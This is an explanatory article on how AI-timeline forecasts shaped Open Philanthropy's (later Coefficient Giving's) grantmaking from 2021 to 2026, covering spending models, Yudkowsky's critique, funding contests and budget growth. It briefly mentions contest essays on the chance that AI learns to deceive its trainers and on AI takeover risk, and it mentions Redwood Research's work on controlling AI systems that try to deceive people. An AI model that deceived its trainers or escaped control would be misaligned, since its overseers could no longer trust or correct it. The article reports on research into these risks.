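Timelines also mattered for the pace of spending. One of Cotra's colleagues had modeled near-termist giving and found that it was best to spend a roughly constant share of the remaining money each year. But Cotra expected longtermist spending on AI to peak, because she thought the best opportunities would come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier than that, funders would know less about the problem and have fewer people to support. Later, other donors might already be funding the field heavily.

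The best period for spending is about 2040 to 2045 if transformative AI arrives in 2050, and about 2022 to 2027 if it arrives in 2032. A funder who moved the expected date from 2050 to 2032 in early 2021 would therefore have had to prepare for peak spending almost immediately instead of in two decades. This follows from Cotra's account of when money would be most useful, though she did not give it as her reason for saying that priorities would change.

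### How a new probability can reorder grants

An invented example shows how a forecast can change the choice between AI and biosecurity. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of AI risk if transformative AI arrives in a certain period, and that its arrival then would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe. If staff think there is a 25% chance of arrival in that period, the expected benefit is

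0.25 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00025,

or a reduction of 0.025 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. A biosecurity programme that costs the same would reduce it by 0.04 points, so biosecurity is the better choice. New evidence then raises the chance of arrival in that period to 60%, and the AI programme becomes the better choice.

| Programme costing $1 billion | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Cost per world saved |
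|---|---|---|
| AI, with a 25% chance of arrival in the period | 0.025 percentage points | $4 trillion |
| AI, with a 40% chance | 0.04 points | $2.5 trillion |
| AI, with a 60% chance | 0.06 points | $1.7 trillion |
| Biosecurity | 0.04 points | $2.5 trillion |

The two programmes are equally good when the probability is 40%. Above that probability, the next $1 billion should go to AI. The manager of a bucket reserved for AI in that period would instead credit the safety programme with 0.1 points both before and after the new evidence.

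These hypothetical programmes are far better value than the one Cotra studied. At $200 trillion per world saved, $1 billion reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 0.0005 percentage points, and the AI programme reduces it by much more at either probability. A new forecast would matter more for weaker grants. If $1 billion removed only 0.01% of AI risk, the cost per world saved would be $400 trillion at 25% and about $167 trillion at 60%, so the grant would be better value than Cotra's last dollar only at 60%.

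The example also assumes that the arrival date affects nothing else, but earlier arrival might leave less time for the work to help. If that halved the work's effect, the AI programme would achieve only 0.03 points at 60%, and biosecurity would still be the better choice.

Even when AI ranks above other causes, funders still have to find grants worth making. When a reader asked Cotra what she would do with $10 billion of her own, she answered that there weren't $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to fund at the time, and that it made sense to save the marginal dollar for better ones. So in 2021, a higher probability of early AI might have led funders to search for grantees more than to move money immediately.

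### Three kinds of disagreement

The calculation needs a single probability, and staff might not agree on one. Cotra identified three sources of disagreement: facts, models and the weight given to debatable hypotheses. Evidence can settle some of these more easily than others.

Cotra would most readily defer to others on facts, often adopting a number from someone who had studied the question more carefully. She would be more hesitant to adopt a better model of one part of the problem, because her own model contained several simplifications, some of which made the forecast date too early and others too late. Correcting only one of them could make the overall forecast worse.

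Disagreements about weights can persist despite new evidence because the weights people choose affect how they interpret it. For example, people with shorter timelines saw how quickly AI models were improving on tests and inferred that a model could match people at 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second, while Cotra assumed 10¹⁶. She distrusted the inference because researchers choose tests that are difficult but feasible for current models, and then write harder ones. Higher test scores would therefore have changed her views less than theirs.

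AI systems earned little revenue in 2021, and Cotra thought they would be earning much more if transformative AI were only five or ten years away. Low revenue was weaker evidence against short timelines for people who expected a sudden leap in AI capabilities, which would come with little economic warning.

Small changes in these judgements could move the date a long way. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, made a version of Cotra's model with a separate hypothesis that a scaled-up GPT-3 would be transformative. With her other assumptions unchanged, that hypothesis implied a median of 2040.

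Cotra thought that changing someone's mind about weights would be slow and often took many hours of conversation. Bets on nearer events could help, but people were reluctant to make them because they could be right about the big picture and still lose on a technicality.

Arguments changed the weights Cotra gave to different hypotheses, even though a disagreement this persistent resembles a difference in worldview. Before her research, she would have put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at perhaps 20% or 25%, and her model lowered this to between 12% and 15%. Reviewers of an early draft then persuaded her to give more weight to hypotheses that implied earlier dates.

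She and the people who disagreed with her were also estimating the same thing, so they could average their probabilities without separate budgets. They would still have to decide whose estimates to include.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, criticised Cotra's forecast in 2021. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had expected AI too late and put the chance of disaster too low. He believed that these views had controlled funding, and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of views he considered saner.

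His two main examples were Cotra's median of about 2050 and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put that risk at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the foundation's view, and that such views would determine MIRI's chances of getting grants.

Yudkowsky published the charge in December 2025 to find out whether insiders could refute it. He asked for evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AI within 30 years, or thought the chance of ruin was above 10%, had been able to direct substantial funding. He also asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that staff were free to disagree in discussion would not change his mind.

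He also did not accept a stated 10% chance of AI by 2036 as a defence. He compared giving that estimate to an expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within a week.

None of the replies is clearly from current staff, and most rely on memory. They are more useful if readers separate the foundation's public position, its staff's private opinions and the aims of its grants.

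### Published estimates and private opinions

Open Philanthropy had no official median timeline, but a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which it funded, largely accepted Yudkowsky's description of its beliefs. The researcher wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin reasonably summarised the organisation's beliefs around 2020. The researcher had seen some of Open Philanthropy's thinking from the inside, but did not remember it trying to promote those numbers.

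Cotra posted a draft of her report on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, but avoided spreading it more widely because some people working on AI risk feared that publicity would encourage others to build more powerful AI. In early 2021 she guessed that very few people outside the AI safety and effective altruism communities had heard of it. Karnofsky later recommended her forecast on his blog. The former researcher thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's opinions, mainly because its staff had a reputation for thinking well, and such deference can spread a forecast without a campaign to promote it.

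The best evidence of disagreement among staff comes from years before the dispute. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that several colleagues had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 higher than her 12–15%. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, recalled in a reply to Yudkowsky that people around the foundation generally had shorter timelines than those in her report, and that some of their close advisers had expected AI within 10 to 20 years.

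Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but not say so publicly, because they feared others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. If this memory is accurate, the published forecasts made the people around the foundation look more confident in long timelines than they were.

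These accounts are consistent with the former researcher's summary, because someone can give AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2036 and still have a median near 2050. Cotra said that only three or four staff members at Open Philanthropy had thought much about timelines, perhaps two of them deeply, and that colleagues deferred to specialists more than she would have liked. One person's report could therefore have a large influence without anyone formally adopting it.

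Karnofsky publicly put the chance of ruin higher than Yudkowsky's description suggests. In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who confidently put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. A reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, apparently written by Karnofsky, confirmed that he held this view for most of the period in dispute.

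The same discussion covers Davidson's takeoff report, which pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's. Open Philanthropy published it about two months after ChatGPT's release, which might suggest that managers had held it back until short timelines became respectable. Someone who helped build the model replied that its basic argument was in place by December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that staff were working seriously on shorter timelines before ChatGPT, although it doesn't show that the work had changed any grants.

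### What the grants were for

Yudkowsky asked about who controlled the money, and a commenter on LessWrong gave the most direct answer. The commenter wrote that many staff concentrated on scenarios where AI came soon and was hard to control, because they thought it was easier to do good in those scenarios. The commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was for scenarios with timelines under 30 years and more than a 10% chance of ruin. If staff had done what was best assuming late and fairly safe AI, their grants would have been very different.

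A funder whose median timeline is late can still have reason to favour early scenarios. In the earlier example of two projects, suppose the funder gives early AI only a 20% chance but thinks success in that case is worth five times as much, because money can change more. The funder should then put about 61% of the budget into early projects. Forethought has since questioned whether money can change more in early scenarios, but staff who believed it could had a reason to favour them.

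The former researcher agreed that the foundation's median timeline estimate had made little difference to its technical grants. Almost everyone preferred to work on earlier and more dangerous scenarios, because they seemed easier to influence.

Critics in the thread replied that a funder's beliefs can affect research in other ways. Applicants learn what a funder wants to hear, and people who disagree may not apply or may not be chosen. The former researcher said staff had tried to prevent this. One staff member had refused to reveal a belief so that grantees would not adopt it, and the researcher found this frustrating at the time. But the researcher could not rule out that some grantees had conformed anyway.

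The record of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI partly conflicts with Yudkowsky's account, because Open Philanthropy counted the possibility of early AI against MIRI's research when it limited the grant. But the grant came before the Cotra and Carlsmith reports, so it can't show whether staff later used those reports as Yudkowsky remembers.

Karnofsky's 2016 essay is stronger evidence against the claim that only late timelines mattered, because he wrote that a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years had led him to give the cause higher priority. The claim that most of the money was for early scenarios is harder to check, because the commenter listed no grants to support it and many grants, such as money for a research centre or a student's training, could be useful whether AI came early or late.

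## The 2022–2023 funding contraction and the AI Worldviews Contest

During 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward by about ten years, to 2040, which gave longtermists a new reason to spend quickly. But Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half that year, and in November the other large funder of work on AI risk collapsed.

### The pause and the higher bar

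Early in 2022, Open Philanthropy aimed to recommend about twice as much money that year as in 2021, and three times as much by 2025. It changed its plans when the stock market fell, as Berger explained in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Much of the loss came from shares in Meta. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that by March 2024 the assets funding its grants had regained about half of their losses but were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

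The other funder was the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its fraud came to light. Open Philanthropy had never received money from FTX, but its staff had expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Berger wrote that the collapse more than halved the funding they expected for work on global catastrophic risks.

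That month, Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments, which covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff kept existing promises and still made some urgent grants that looked especially strong. They invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money, but judged those applications by the usual longtermist standard, according to *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*.

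The pause ended around the new year. Karnofsky described the new funding bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023). Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-associated funders. They compared grants in pairs, asking which they would choose if they could make only one. They divided the ranking into tiers, using rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition. Then they worked out how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years.

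They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers and some of the fifth. Between 40% and 70% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist money from those 18 months would have met this standard, and Karnofsky's best guess was 55%. A reader counted 142 published grants from the period, worth about $235 million. At 55%, roughly $130 million would have met the new bar.

One grant that fell below the funding bar helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made money look abundant when Open Philanthropy approved the purchase. Staff later asked the owner to sell.

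### A bar derived from a budget

Karnofsky would have preferred to compare each grant with the last longtermist dollar, as Cotra had been trying to do in 2021. But no attempt he had seen had produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to act on. Staff therefore chose a budget first and used it to set the bar for grants.

When the Future Fund collapsed, good projects lost their funder and turned to Open Philanthropy. If longtermist work has a separate, fixed budget, more good applications mean a higher bar for funding, whereas if all causes compete for the same money, some of it should move from other causes to the longtermist projects. In January 2023 staff raised the bar and left the size of the budget to a separate review. Meanwhile, they assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30–50% of all the money, although Karnofsky had suggested at least 50% in 2018.

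The budget also implied a view about timing. Karnofsky calculated that with investment returns of 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the initial capital each year would use it up in about 20 years. He chose to spend at roughly half that rate, or about 4% a year on those figures, at which the capital would never run out. Cook and Corlouer had recommended that AI risk funders together spend at least 5%.

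One reader, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't considering spending its AI money within 5 to 10 years, since many forecasts had shortened. Karnofsky replied in March that even a median well below 20 years would not obviously justify spending all the capital in less than 20. He said extra money might be especially useful in a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when people would understand the situation much better, and that a 10–25% chance of longer timelines was also some reason to save. He would have favoured faster spending if the grants below the bar had been good enough, but after reviewing the ranking he thought they weren't.

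Karnofsky was using timelines as probabilities to decide how fast to spend a shared budget. The chance of late AI by itself justifies saving only about 10–25% of the money, leaving investment returns aside and assuming the logarithmic returns that Open Philanthropy uses when it lacks clear data. The argument for slow spending therefore depends mostly on crunch time, and on funders recognising it early enough to spend what they have saved. Cook agreed with Karnofsky and said his own models allowed for a crunch time after a "fire alarm", when a funder could spend a large fraction of the remaining capital.

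### Spending from 2021 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's total giving kept growing despite the losses. The figures below come from its annual reviews, including Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*.

| Year | Total recommended | Longtermist or GCR grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over $400 million | No annual total known |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | Higher than in 2021, but no annual total known |
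| 2023 | Over $750 million | Not much higher than in 2022, and no annual total known |

Open Philanthropy reported that, through the end of 2022, about 70% of all its funding had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist work. Subtracting the money for GiveWell's charities from each year's total does not give a reliable annual split, because Open Philanthropy granted some money the year after allocating it.

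The contraction therefore mainly reduced the money longtermists had expected and the range of projects that could get funding. Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants do not seem to have fallen. They had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while programme staff had only doubled. Berger thought the organisation had hired too slowly, and in 2023 it expanded this work mostly by recruiting. An autumn newsletter advertised more than 20 positions.

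### New leaders and a new name

Separate chief executives had run the two portfolios since 2021. Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep AI, biosecurity and the related worldview investigations, while Berger would run global health and wellbeing. Each portfolio kept its own measure of success, but there were still no separate measures for early and late AI timelines.

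In February 2023, Karnofsky announced a leave of absence to work directly on AI safety. The first reason he gave in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* was that transformative AI might arrive soon, possibly within the decade. He did not think this was more likely than not, but it was too likely for his comfort. He thought he might help more by working on safety standards for AI companies than by making grants. He had also always wanted to build several organisations, and had been discussing his succession since 2018.

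Karnofsky (2023) reported in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that Berger became sole chief executive in July and Emily Oehlsen took over global health and wellbeing. Karnofsky stayed on as director of AI strategy until April 2024, when he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to continue his work on AI risk. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he also said that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions. He is married to Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic.

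When Karnofsky announced his leave, a reader asked whether longtermist giving might shrink under Berger, who seemed to favour global health. Moskovitz replied that he expected it to grow. He thought Open Philanthropy was giving too little to reducing existential risk. His reasons were that the Future Fund no longer existed and that he had "updated towards shorter AI timelines in the past ~5 years". He said that Tuna, Berger and Karnofsky mostly shared his conclusion.

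This is direct evidence that timelines influenced the budget, since Moskovitz and Tuna have the final say over it. He did not give a date, a probability or a sum of money, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the expected increase was due to timelines and how much to the loss of the Future Fund.

Moskovitz added that his conclusion held even without "longtermism math". Later in 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", explaining that AI and biological risks were not only long-term issues because both could threaten many lives in the near future. Shorter timelines strengthen that argument for AI, but Open Philanthropy did not mention a forecast in its explanation, and the danger from pandemics does not depend on one. The new name made it easier for someone who cared only about people alive today to support a portfolio that in 2018 would have belonged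 to a worldview they rejected.

### The case for moving money to catastrophic risks

At the end of 2022, staff began reviewing how to divide money between the two portfolios so they could make a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz. Berger hoped to have a "house view" by the end of 2023. In the review, staff favoured putting more of the next available money into global catastrophic risks, as long as they could find sufficiently cost-effective grants.

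One argument was that the fall in assets should reduce spending on global health more than spending on catastrophic risks. Berger thought many global health grants did about the same amount of good per dollar, so they were close to the bar, while grants to reduce catastrophic risks varied much more. Suppose the funded health grants all do between 1 and 1.2 times as much good per dollar as the bar requires, and the funded catastrophic risk grants range evenly from 1 to 5 times. Raising both bars by a quarter would eliminate all the health grants but only about 6% of the others. This argument treats the portfolios as parts of one system, because a funder with two independent buckets would not need to raise the bars together.

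The loss of the Future Fund was another argument for spending more. If returns are logarithmic, halving the money in a field doubles the value of an extra dollar. Berger therefore expected the marginal value of this work to have more than doubled. Cotra's 2022 forecast could have had a similar effect on AI work. It more than doubled her probability of transformative AI by 2036, which would also more than double the value of a grant that only mattered if transformative AI arrived by then. Either change could explain an increase in spending after 2022.

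Berger also said that politicians and the public were paying much more attention to AI, but few other philanthropists were funding work on its risks. New laws, summits and government safety institutes suggested to him that progress was more feasible. Rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI and to consider the cause more important. Some colleagues had been less surprised because they already thought such breakthroughs likely. He did not say whether his own median date had moved.

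Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar and aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. Staff estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, although growth might have begun to slow. If growth stopped, they would have to choose between lowering the bar and moving money to other work.

Beliefs about AI affected the budget through a deliberate review, which also considered estimates of what extra money would achieve. This was closer to resizing a bucket than to entering a new probability in a formula. The larger budget was still open to people with any AI timeline.

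### The Future Fund's thresholds

Two months before its collapse, the Future Fund had come much closer to publishing such a formula. In September 2022, it offered prizes for work that changed its estimates about AI. Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations before joining the fund, supplied the starting probabilities. The fund published them with the levels that would significantly alter its thinking:

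| Question | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will humanity lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070? | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | None |

An analysis that moved an estimate to one of these thresholds would earn $500,000, or $1.5 million if it moved the chance of catastrophe, or of AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75%. The fund said that learning it was wrong would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". A panel of superforecasters would check the fund's judging, because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions on AI risk would admit a mistake.

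A threshold like this is the break-even point in an expected-value comparison. In the earlier example of two $1 billion programmes, that point was a 40% chance of AI arriving in the relevant period. A funder who knows the break-even point can say in advance which evidence would change the decision. The manager of a bucket for early AI would have no such threshold, because they ignore the chance of late AI.

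Multiplying the Future Fund's 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and its 15% chance of catastrophe from AGI gives a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe, if the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives that early. Using the fund's two thresholds for AGI by 2043 changes this result to 1.5% or about 6.8%, and using its thresholds for catastrophe changes it to 1.4% or 7%. Each lower threshold roughly halves the expected danger, and each upper one multiplies it by about 2.3. The lower threshold for AGI by 2100 is also half the original estimate, but an upper one on the same scale would exceed 100%, which may be why the fund didn't set one. The fund did not publish this calculation, but it described its probabilities as fair betting odds, which is also how expected-value calculations treat probabilities.

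The deal Karnofsky imagined in 2018 also used thresholds, but it moved money between worldviews with different values. The Future Fund had a single aim, improving humanity's long-term prospects, so it could use a new probability without first negotiating between worldviews. However, its rule didn't specify how much money would move at each threshold. The rule was never tested, because the staff resigned in November, a month before the contest was due to close, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

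### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy announced that it would run a successor on 21 November 2022, in Schukraft's *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The contest opened in March 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants could address one of two questions:

- What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
- If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

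Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost. Judges from the longtermist and global health teams gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts. The organisation kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's opinions.

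The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. The AGI estimates ran from the Future Fund's lower threshold to its upper one, and the catastrophe estimates covered a wider range than the gap between the Fund's thresholds for catastrophe. By the Future Fund's standards, the most sceptical and the most worried judges disagreed enough to justify different funding strategies, but none of them had a budget to spend on their own view.

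No judge considered AGI by 2043 more likely than not, even though the contest opened more than three months after the release of ChatGPT. This fits Yudkowsky's recollection in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that leaders who disagreed with Cotra's original median generally expected AI later. But the judges were only a sample of the staff, and AGI is a stricter standard than the transformative AI Cotra forecast.

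### The winning essays

The contest drew 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy announced six winners in September 2023. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on AGI by 2043, pointed out in the comments on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that only one of the winning essays was mainly about timelines. In the winning essay on timelines, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expect to become much richer soon, or to die, have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors believe transformative AI is close. Because rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was not close or the markets were wrong.

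The essay shared first prize but did not convince everyone. Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that markets were ignoring AGI. He added that it would be interesting if the essay led Open Philanthropy to borrow money. A funder confident that AGI was close and that markets had missed it might want to borrow at low rates and spend sooner. Matthew Barnett valued the attempt to test whether markets were ignoring AGI but doubted the prediction about interest rates, because investors excited by AI might save more and push rates down.

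The other five essays argued that the risk was lower than many people in AI safety believed. Quintin Pope, who also won a first prize, argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable while its good behaviour fails to keep up. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI would learn by default to deceive its trainers. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of a takeover from how often comparable events had happened, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people was probably safe. Alex Bates combined many people's estimates for each step towards a catastrophe and found that this made low-risk futures more likely.

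Readers objected to Bates's way of averaging. Zach Stein-Perlman thought Bates should have used the ordinary average. Jaime Sevilla replied that the geometric mean of odds had performed better in past forecasts, and that Bates's more serious mistake was to treat people's answers about each step as independent. Anyone who wanted a single probability from the contest judges would also have to choose an averaging method. The ordinary average of their lowest and highest probabilities of catastrophe, 5% and 50%, is 27.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 19%.

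Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament whose superforecasters had been much more sceptical than Cotra. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to "our AI worldview". The phrase referred to a set of beliefs that informed the foundation's grants, not to one of the worldviews with its own share of the money.

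A reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft answered that the foundation had no single view on these questions, and that the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their beliefs and did not endorse every conclusion. Schukraft gave no estimates from before and after the contest, so it is unknown whether anyone became more or less confident about AGI by 2043.

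The contest rules did not link any probability to a change in funding. No known public document shows that Open Philanthropy adopted thresholds like the Future Fund's at any other time, though staff may have had private ones. The published plan to double spending on catastrophic risks depended on finding enough grants above the bar, and Berger expected to revisit the division between the portfolios before the end of 2026, regardless of whether forecasts changed.

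## The growth of AI and biosecurity grants from 2024 to 2026

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had far exceeded its 2024 plan to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, gave the new figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and named shorter AI timelines as one reason for the growth. But over the same two years, the foundation's main donors had become richer, it had begun to expect large sums from new donors, and it had found more projects worth funding.

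### The reported figures

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | No figure known |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| AI governance and policy team | No figure known | Over $140 million | No figure known |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
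| All giving | $650 million | Over $1 billion | About $2 billion expected |

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as people intend and on noticing when they don't. Berger reported in his March 2026 letter that the team funding this research made more than 200 grants in 2025. Oehlsen's larger category also includes security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people for the field). If the category includes all the technical team's grants, they account for $111 million of its $183 million increase in 2025, and the rest of the category grew by about 59%. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million in this category, slightly more than in all of 2025.

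It is unclear whether the category includes grants for AI governance and policy. The AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Another of its advertisements, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, gave an expected total of over $500 million for all catastrophic risks that year. AI and biosecurity grants come to $416 million if the category already includes governance, and to about $556 million if it does not. The second total fits the forecast better, but grants for work that spans several risks could also explain why the forecast exceeds $416 million. AI's total for 2025 could therefore be anywhere from $351 million to about $490 million.

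The foundation gave less in total in 2024 than in 2023, when it recommended over $750 million, so growth in its overall budget looks somewhat faster when measured from 2024 than from 2023.

### Commitments and the $2 billion total

Oehlsen's AI figures are commitments, some of which cover several years. Epoch AI's latest renewal is for $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive people. If the foundation pays both in equal yearly instalments, it will pay only about $58 million of that $138 million in the first year. Payments may therefore have grown more slowly than commitments, but yearly payment totals are not known.

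The $2 billion figure comes from *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger for the news outlet Semafor. The known parts seem to add up to more than that, since AI and biosecurity account for at least $1.15 billion and Coefficient Giving had also promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026.

The totals are consistent if the $2 billion includes only the GiveWell grants already made. Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of them by 30 November (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Adding AI and biosecurity brings the sum to about $1.52 billion, which leaves about $480 million of the $2 billion for farm animals, science, economic growth and other work. Those causes received very roughly $400 million in 2025, which is that year's total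 minus catastrophic risks and about $100 million for GiveWell.

Berger also told Smith that the foundation had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as "last year". If he meant all of 2025, its 2026 spending had passed $2 billion by early September. He may have been counting commitments, including the promise to GiveWell, or comparing the same months of both years.

AI's share of the budget depends on how one treats that promise.

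| Year and method | AI | Biosecurity | All other giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26% | 5% | $452 million |
| 2025 | About 35% | About 6.5% | About $580 million |
| 2026, with GiveWell grants made so far | About 50% | About 8% | About $850 million |
| 2026, with the full GiveWell commitment | About 38% | About 6% | About $1.5 billion |

These shares use Oehlsen's category for AI, so they are too low if that category leaves out governance. By the last method, AI's share barely changed between 2025 and 2026, even though AI grants nearly tripled.

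Outsiders cannot check the shares against the public list of grants. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the foundation's grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied about 15% of what the foundation raised or directed in 2024. Some of the AI and biosecurity money is also invested in for-profit companies, and Oehlsen did not say whether her totals include these investments. Coefficient Giving will pass any equity it receives to a malaria charity, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

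### Berger's change of mind

Berger spent most of his career at the foundation on global health and wellbeing. He wrote in his March 2026 letter that he had always been glad his colleagues were working on AI risk, but had at first doubted that the work was as important or as tractable as they thought. At the start of each of the last few years, he had also half expected AI progress to slow down.

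It had not, and he now thought that people with short AGI timelines had predicted events far better than he had. He cited Epoch AI's capabilities index, which showed no sign of slowing, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which seemed to be growing faster. AI systems had begun to do large parts of engineering projects, such as building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. New models were also passing tests much sooner than most superforecasters or specialists had predicted. He now expected fast progress to continue by default.

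A good record of predicting AI test scores is only indirect evidence about when AI will transform the world. Someone could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about how quickly companies will adopt AI, or whether it can do years of research without help. Berger also pointed out that expecting recent trends to continue can drive financial bubbles.

The record is still a reason to trust one group more. Suppose Berger started out thinking short and long timelines were equally likely, and that people with short timelines had put a 60% chance on the progress that followed, while people with long timelines had put 20% on it. If he treats the two views as rival hypotheses, he should now put 75% on the first group being right. But if each view had its own bucket, he could reach the same conclusion without moving any money.

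He did not give his old or new median, or say how far his views had moved, and he did not expect AI giving to rise as a direct result. He described a "diversified approach" of supporting work that seemed useful in many possible futures. He warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff were short of time and some would be helping to found organisations that could not use large sums until 2027 or 2028.

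In May, Coefficient Giving expected to move around $1 billion across AI and biosecurity that year, and by September Oehlsen expected to exceed that sum in AI alone. Berger had already changed his mind when he gave his earlier, much more cautious forecast, so either timelines shortened again during the spring or something else let the foundation spend faster.

### Oehlsen's reasons for growing faster

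Oehlsen, who took charge of AI grants in March 2025, said one of the two main reasons for the growth was that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Her AI timelines had also shortened because of rapid progress in AI, systems that write software with little help, the revenue growth of leading AI companies, and her daily use of AI. She was unsure when transformative AI would arrive and thought most of the foundation's work was worth doing even if it came late.

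Her colleague George Rosenfeld, deputy director for catastrophic risks, had expressed similar views in an April letter to family and friends, which Coefficient Giving later published as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026). Such a personal letter suggests that the leaders did not adopt the argument just to explain their grants.

The other reason was that more donors might soon support this work. Smith cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give close to $40 billion, about 20 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. Berger told Smith that the foundation had "basically no idea" how much would reach it, because so many individuals would decide for themselves.

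A funder that expects new donors has a reason to spend now, even if its timelines have not changed. Suppose a field receives $1 billion this year and will receive $4 billion a year once the new donors arrive. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does four times as much good today as it will then. Oehlsen added that organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

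Oehlsen's two reasons do not always support the same grants. Helping an organisation prepare for much larger donations in 2028 is worthwhile only if it will still have useful work to do then. Someone nearly certain that AI will transform the world in 2027 would spend quickly but care little about building up organisations for later donors. Oehlsen thought transformative AI was possible soon but not certain, so both reasons could apply.

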